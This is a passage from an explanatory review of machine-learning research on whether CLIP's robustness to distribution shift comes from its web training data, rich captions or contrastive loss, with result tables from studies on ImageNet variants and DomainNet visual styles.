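| ImageNet-R | 6.2 | 1.5 | 18.9 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.2 | 0.8 | 16.3 | −0.4 |
| ObjectNet | 4.3 | 0.5 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 4.2 | 0.7 | 11.0 | 0.0 |

The advantage almost disappears. Shi and colleagues measure it as distance from the fitted baseline, and it falls from 2.6 to 0.8 points for YFCC models and from 6.0 points to zero for LAION models. The fit also improves greatly. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet accuracy alone explains 22% of the variation among the models in the LAION comparison, while the two references together explain 98%.

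The plane also worked fairly well for models that Shi and colleagues had not used to fit it. For LAION models downloaded from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 to 1.3 points. These models still had an advantage of 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, down from 39.8, and small deficits on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. Shi and colleagues could not apply the method to OpenAI's CLIP because the method requires a test set drawn from the training distribution, and OpenAI has not released one.

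The ImageNetV2 row supports the home-advantage explanation especially well. The apparent gain is nearly the same for YFCC and LAION, and Nguyen and colleagues found that models trained on any of their six web sources fall on the same line on this test. A gain that hardly depends on the web source probably comes from not training on ImageNet. But on ImageNet-R, the gain with one reference is three times as large for LAION as for YFCC, so the contents of the source must matter there.

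### What the objection does to the claim about data

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers. This contradicts Fang and colleagues' description of CLIP as robust, but not their claim that the training data cause the difference. A model's accuracy on the LAION reference depends largely on its training data. Comparing models with equal LAION accuracy therefore removes much of the data's effect, so one would expect no gap in robustness if the data were the whole cause. If the contrastive loss or language made CLIP robust independently of the images, CLIP should have kept some advantage.

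The result counts against the broader claim that web data give a model a general ability to handle unfamiliar pictures. The models seem to do well under shift to about the extent that they do well on pictures from their own sources, and the 2024 experiment with renditions also suggests this.

The LAION reference set also has a weakness. Shi and colleagues assume that the two reference sets are much closer to each other than to the shifted tests, such as ImageNet-Sketch. But at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION collection consists of renditions, so a test set drawn from LAION probably contains some too, unless the caption matching happened to exclude them. Controlling for accuracy on that test set would then partly control for accuracy on drawings, which ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch measure. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether these tests are still out-of-distribution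 for models trained on web data.

Nguyen and colleagues had already defended the single reference on other grounds in 2022. They argue that "in-distribution" has no clear meaning for models trained on large general collections, and define robustness as a comparison between two related test sets, whatever the model trained on. People recognise objects about equally well in both, so an ideal model should too. By this definition, OpenAI's CLIP is more robust than a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy. Its 35-point lead on sketches is useful to someone who needs to classify them, even if the lead comes from training on sketches. The definition describes how a model behaves, while Shi and colleagues measure whether the model does better than its familiarity with the pictures would explain.

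The objection applies most strongly to comparisons between web-trained models and ImageNet classifiers, including the 4.5-point advantage estimated earlier for the YFCC models. Changing the reference should not create a large difference between the contrastive models and classifiers trained on ImageNet-Captions, or between the two YFCC models that Fang and colleagues compared, because the models in each pair learned from the same pictures. The main result on renditions is also unaffected, because it compares the accuracies of models that do almost equally well on photographs.

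## Captions against labels when images span several visual styles

ImageNet-Captions consists almost entirely of photographs, so the experiments on it could not show whether language helps a model connect photographs with drawings or paintings.

Captions could help more than class labels when images span several styles, because they can include information that labels lack. A caption can name the style, as in "a sketch of a banana", which might help a model to separate what a picture shows from how it looks. It can also mention details such as the banana's curved shape, which remain visible in a sketch when the colour is gone. The captions of a photographed banana and a sketched banana also share the word "banana", so training pulls both pictures towards similar text vectors, but a shared class label has the same effect.

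### Five styles added to ImageNet-Captions

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues mixed styles under controlled conditions by adding pictures from DomainNet to ImageNet-Captions. DomainNet has 345 classes in six styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and very simple doodles called "quickdraw".

They chose 15 test classes, including banana, lion, penguin and traffic light. Each test uses pictures of these 15 classes in a single style, and the model must choose among all 345 classes. For each test style, they built four training mixtures. With sketches as the test style, the mixtures are:

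- **Photographs only:** ImageNet-Captions and DomainNet's photographs. This mixture shows how well a model recognises sketches when it has learned almost entirely from photographs.
- **Other styles added:** photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings and quickdraw pictures of all classes, but no sketches. This tests whether variety helps with an entirely new style.
- **Some sketches added:** photographs of all classes and sketches of the 330 classes outside the test. This tests whether a model that has learned from photographs of lions and sketches of dogs can recognise a sketch of a lion.
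- **Other styles and some sketches added:** all of the above, still without any sketches of the 15 test classes.

The mixtures for each test style are about the same size, although the photograph-only one is slightly smaller, so size explains little of the difference between them.

Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP-style models and classifiers on these mixtures, using a ResNet-50 image encoder and the same image augmentation for both. They largely followed Fang and colleagues' settings, so the two kinds of model again differ in optimiser and training length.

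The classifiers also needed a common list of classes. ImageNet distinguishes more than 100 dog breeds, while DomainNet has only the class "dog". Kempf and colleagues assigned 450 ImageNet classes to DomainNet classes and kept the other 550 separate, for a total of 895. The classifier learns that a photographed beagle and a sketched dog are in the same class, but it no longer learns the breed. A CLIP-style model can still learn the breed if the Flickr text mentions it.

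### Both kinds of model gain from variety

The table compares training only on photographs with training on all the other styles. Neither training set contains DomainNet pictures in the test style.

| Test style | CLIP-style, photographs only (%) | CLIP-style, other styles added (%) | Gain (points) | Classifier, photographs only (%) | Classifier, other styles added (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
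| Sketch | 19.5 | 30.1 | +10.6 | 15.0 | 27.4 | +12.4 |
| Clip art | 20.3 | 27.4 | +7.1 | 17.6 | 30.8 | +13.2 |
| Painting | 34.1 | 33.8 | −0.3 | 32.6 | 35.7 | +3.1 |
| Infographic | 11.8 | 13.6 | +1.8 | 10.9 | 14.5 | +3.6 |
| Quickdraw | 0.8 | 4.8 | +4.0 | 0.7 | 10.1 | +9.4 |

Unlike the experiments with photographs from LAION, this one adds some styles to the training data and tests on another, so it can show whether variety helps with an unfamiliar style. Variety clearly helps with sketches and clip art. The CLIP-style model's accuracy on sketches rises by half with no sketches added to its training data. Variety helps little with infographics and not at all with paintings.

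The benefit also depends on which styles the training set contains. When Kempf and colleagues added styles one at a time, clip art and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and quickdraw pictures had little effect or did slight harm. Sketches helped most with clip art. Resemblance to the test images therefore still matters, but images in a different, similar style can provide it. Variety does not fully replace training on sketches of the test classes, since a CLIP-style model that had also trained on sketches of the 15 test classes reached 44.3%.

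The pattern was similar with two other image encoders and with SigLIP's loss. The gains were smaller when CC-12M replaced ImageNet-Captions, with sketch accuracy rising only from 48.3% to 51.2%. Kempf and colleagues note that CC-12M already contains many sketches and clip-art images.

In this comparison, classifiers gain more than CLIP-style models on all five test styles when other visual styles are added to the training photographs. With photographs only, the CLIP-style models lead by 0.1 to 4.5 points. With the other styles added, they lead only on sketches and trail on the other four. If language helped to connect styles, the CLIP-style models should have gained more from the variety than the classifiers did.

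Some of these differences are uncertain. On clip art, for example, Kempf and colleagues report 27.4 ± 1.2% for the CLIP-style models and 30.8 ± 2.1% for the classifiers. The test also covers only 15 classes, so a few unusual ones could affect the result. But nothing in the table suggests that captions make a model better at using varied styles.

### Why the robustness plots can favour CLIP

The paper's main text describes CLIP as consistently better than the classifiers, but its appendix calls CLIP's robustness only "slightly higher" and notes that classifiers sometimes do as well when a whole style is missing from training.

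The main text compares models using plots of effective robustness, not raw accuracy. An invented example shows how a model can have lower accuracy on clip art but higher effective robustness. Suppose a classifier scores 55% on the reference test and 22% on clip art partway through training, then 70% and 30.8% when fully trained. A CLIP-style model that finishes at 55% and 27.4% is 3.4 points worse on clip art than the fully trained classifier, but 5.4 points better than the classifier was at the same reference accuracy.

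Something like this may have happened here, because captions are a less efficient training signal than labels on ImageNet-Captions. The paper's tables don't include the reference accuracies, so they don't show how large the correction is. Poorly learned class names may also have raised CLIP's effective robustness, in the same way as random guessing.

### Bias towards classes seen in the test style

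The CLIP-style models have a clearer lead when the training set includes the test style but lacks the 15 test classes in that style. The next table gives the results after Kempf and colleagues add pictures of the other 330 classes in the test style to the varied mixture.

| Test style | CLIP-style, test style absent (%) | CLIP-style, 330 classes added (%) | Classifier, test style absent (%) | Classifier, 330 classes added (%) |
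|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 30.1 | 28.1 | 27.4 | 22.2 |
| Clip art | 27.4 | 27.6 | 30.8 | 25.0 |
| Painting | 33.8 | 34.6 | 35.7 | 28.6 |
| Quickdraw | 4.8 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 0.7 |

The classifiers get worse on all four styles, by 5.2 to 9.4 points, even though one might expect sketches of other classes to help a model recognise a sketched lion. The CLIP-style models change little except on quickdraw, so CLIP's lead in this setting comes mostly from the classifiers' decline.

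Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models were using a shortcut. Every sketch in the training data belongs to one of the 330 classes, so a model can learn never to choose one of the other 15 for a sketch. To test this, they replaced the DomainNet sketches with ImageNet-Sketch images of classes that do not occur in DomainNet. The models could still learn what sketches look like, but the classes they had seen as sketches were no longer possible answers in the test. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9% for the CLIP-style model and from 22.2% to 30.1% for the classifier, so both had evidently used the shortcut.

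### Template captions cannot show the value of rich text

Kempf and colleagues suggest that rich captions may explain CLIP's advantage over the classifiers. Their experiment provides little support for this because the DomainNet pictures they added have no rich captions. Each caption follows one of six templates, such as "a {domain} depicting a {class}". Half the time, the {domain} slot contains a general word such as "image", and otherwise it names the style, such as "painting" or "sketch". No template mentions colour, shape, parts or surroundings.

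Only the photographs from ImageNet-Captions have free text, and Kempf and colleagues never shortened that text or replaced it with templates. Their comparison of CLIP-style models with classifiers changes the loss, the optimiser and the text together. CLIP also leads by 4.5 points on sketches after training only on photographs, so at least part of its advantage does not depend on captions for drawings.

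Kempf and colleagues varied the style words in one experiment, on quickdraw. They trained a CLIP-style model on the varied mixture with quickdraw pictures of 330 classes. The model recognised 50.7% of quickdraw pictures from those classes but only 1.7% from the 15 test classes. They suspected that words such as "doodle" led the model to place quickdraw pictures in a separate region, far from photographs of the same objects.

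They therefore trained another model using only general words such as "image" and "picture". The vectors of quickdraw pictures moved closer to those of other styles, but accuracy on the test classes fell to 0.7%. So style words were not the main reason for the failure.

The new model still processed quickdraw pictures differently in the intermediate layers of its image encoder, where these pictures shared fewer important neurons with pictures in other styles. Kempf and colleagues conclude that a model needs shared processing in these layers to generalise to new combinations of class and style. Text can bring the final vectors together without producing that shared processing.

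### Descriptive text and uneven classes

Wen and colleagues found that richer text makes CLIP-style models trained on ImageNet photographs more robust to uneven class sizes. This does not show that rich captions help a model recognise sketches.

Their classifiers gained a similar advantage without captions when the list of classes changed at every training step. Each list contained the classes in the current batch plus others drawn at random, with common classes more likely to be drawn, to reach a chosen length. On ImageNet-Captions, a list of about 100 classes worked best. Predictions then depended on class size about as little as those of CLIP-style models trained on templates.

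This offers another possible explanation for the results on DomainNet. A training set with sketches of 330 classes and none of the other 15 is extremely uneven within that style. An ordinary classifier compares each sketch with every class, so every sketch trains it not to choose the 15 classes that never occur as sketches. A CLIP-style model compares each sketch only with the texts in the batch, which might weaken this bias. Neither group tested this explanation by training classifiers with a changing list of classes on Kempf and colleagues' mixtures.

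Wen and colleagues also removed all training pictures of some classes. A CLIP-style model with OpenAI's frozen text encoder still recognised many pictures of these classes. A classifier improved only slightly when it used the same encoder's vectors as fixed class weights, but it came close to the CLIP-style model when it was also trained with a changing list of classes. Language does help here, because the text encoder supplies a useful vector even for a class with no training pictures, but the classifier gets this benefit from class names in a simple template and does not need rich captions.

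### A theory of why rich captions might help

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues dispute Fang and colleagues' conclusion in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (2023). They use a simplified mathematical model and several experiments to argue that both the contrastive loss and rich captions contribute to robustness.

Their main example is a training set in which nearly all cows stand on grass. Cows vary in appearance more than grass does, so a classifier can easily learn to rely on the grass. CLIP-style training also has to distinguish pictures within a class, because each has its own caption. If the captions describe individual cows, the model has a reason to learn what cows look like. In a linear model with two classes, $y'=+1$ and $y'=-1$, the similarity between a picture and the prompt for class $y'$ is approximately

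$$y'\left[(1+\sigma^2)\,z_{\mathrm{core}}+(2p-1)\,z_{\mathrm{spu}}\right]$$

where $z_{\mathrm{core}}$ describes the animal, $z_{\mathrm{spu}}$ describes the background, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the animal's appearance within a class, and $p$ is the share of training pictures with the usual background. Greater variation gives the animal more weight, provided the captions describe it. For $\sigma=1$ and $p$ close to 1, the model classifies about 69% of pictures with the wrong background correctly when captions describe the variation, and about 50% when they only name the animal and background. A classifier gets at most a third right. Captions can also help across classes. If a caption for a wolf mentions a leafless tree behind it, the model can learn that trees need not be green.

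This theory covers only shifts in which a feature looks the same in training and testing and only its connection with the class changes. A cow on a beach is an example, but a pencil sketch changes the appearance of the cow itself. The theory is therefore more relevant to ObjectNet's varied backgrounds than to new visual styles. Caption-trained models did have a small advantage on ObjectNet in the original experiments.

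### Replacing captions with labels

Xue and colleagues first tested the effect of richer text on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. Models had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In training, 99.5% of the lower digits had a blue background and 99.5% of the higher ones had a red background, but the test used random colours. The "captions" were lists of numbers that gave either the exact digit and shade or only their general categories. CLIP-style models became more robust as the captions identified the digit more precisely, and eventually outperformed a classifier. Identifying the exact shade made little difference.

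This experiment varies richness directly and its results agree with the theory, but it uses artificial captions designed to separate the useful feature from the misleading one. Real captions may describe the background in more detail than the object.

Xue and colleagues also used two collections of real pictures and captions. These were MSCOCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 object classes, and a selection of 296,801 web pictures from Conceptual Captions, covering 316 ImageNet classes. They compared CLIP-style training on the original captions with training on captions reduced to class labels, using networks of 11 widths, from 16 to 8,192 units. They averaged test results over ImageNet and five shifted versions, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

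Models trained on labels were less robust than those trained on full captions. The paper shows this only in a plot, without listing the accuracies, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

The training method is a more serious limitation. Xue and colleagues froze OpenAI's pretrained image and text encoders and trained only a small three-layer network on top of each. Both versions therefore started with what OpenAI's CLIP had learned from 400 million image-text pairs. The experiment suggests that rich captions help preserve or use existing robustness when someone adapts CLIP to a smaller dataset, but it does not show that they create robustness in an image encoder trained from scratch.

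In a separate experiment, Xue and colleagues trained the full encoders from scratch and changed the loss so that it no longer contrasted pictures and texts within the same class. The models became less robust, as the theory predicts. This supports the idea that the loss contributes to robustness when captions distinguish pictures within a class, but the experiment did not vary the captions. The same change had no clear effect when they trained only the small networks on top of frozen encoders.

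### Newer tests of captions

More recent studies give mixed results, and most test something other than a change of style. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) trains CLIP to resist deliberate attacks and finds that captions are significantly better supervision than class labels. The result shows that detailed text can help with some kinds of robustness, but not that it helps under natural shifts.

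*Robust Onion* (2026) studies object detectors that locate the objects named in a text, and finds that the detail of the training captions has only a weak effect on robustness to degraded images. It compares three training datasets that describe pictures from the same collection, one with simple expressions, one with descriptions of appearance and one with longer, more elaborate text. Adding words about pixelation or low resolution to the test text did not help robustness either.

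*SuperCLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP's performance tends to fall as the share of long, detailed captions in its training data rises. The paper proposes adding a classification objective, which makes better use of the details than the contrastive loss alone. How much a caption helps therefore depends on the training objective as well as the caption's content.

Liu and colleagues found that CLIP groups pictures by object type, while DINO responds more to colour and style. This hints that language might help a model connect pictures of the same type of object across styles. But DINO learns from neither text nor labels, so class labels might have had the same effect as captions.

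*Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) compares captions with labels more directly, keeping the architecture, optimisation and computing budget fixed. It tests whether the two kinds of supervision produce different image representations even when accuracy is similar. Its dataset, CUB-200, contains only photographs of birds, so the comparison does not extend to drawings or paintings.

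A direct test would need photographs, drawings and paintings that all have both reliable labels and detailed captions. Researchers could train CLIP-style models on the same pictures paired with class names alone, class names plus style words, or full descriptions. They could then compare these models with classifiers on a style left out of training. Feuer and colleagues' JANuS could provide some of the web pictures and captions, but many of its labels come from caption matching or another model.
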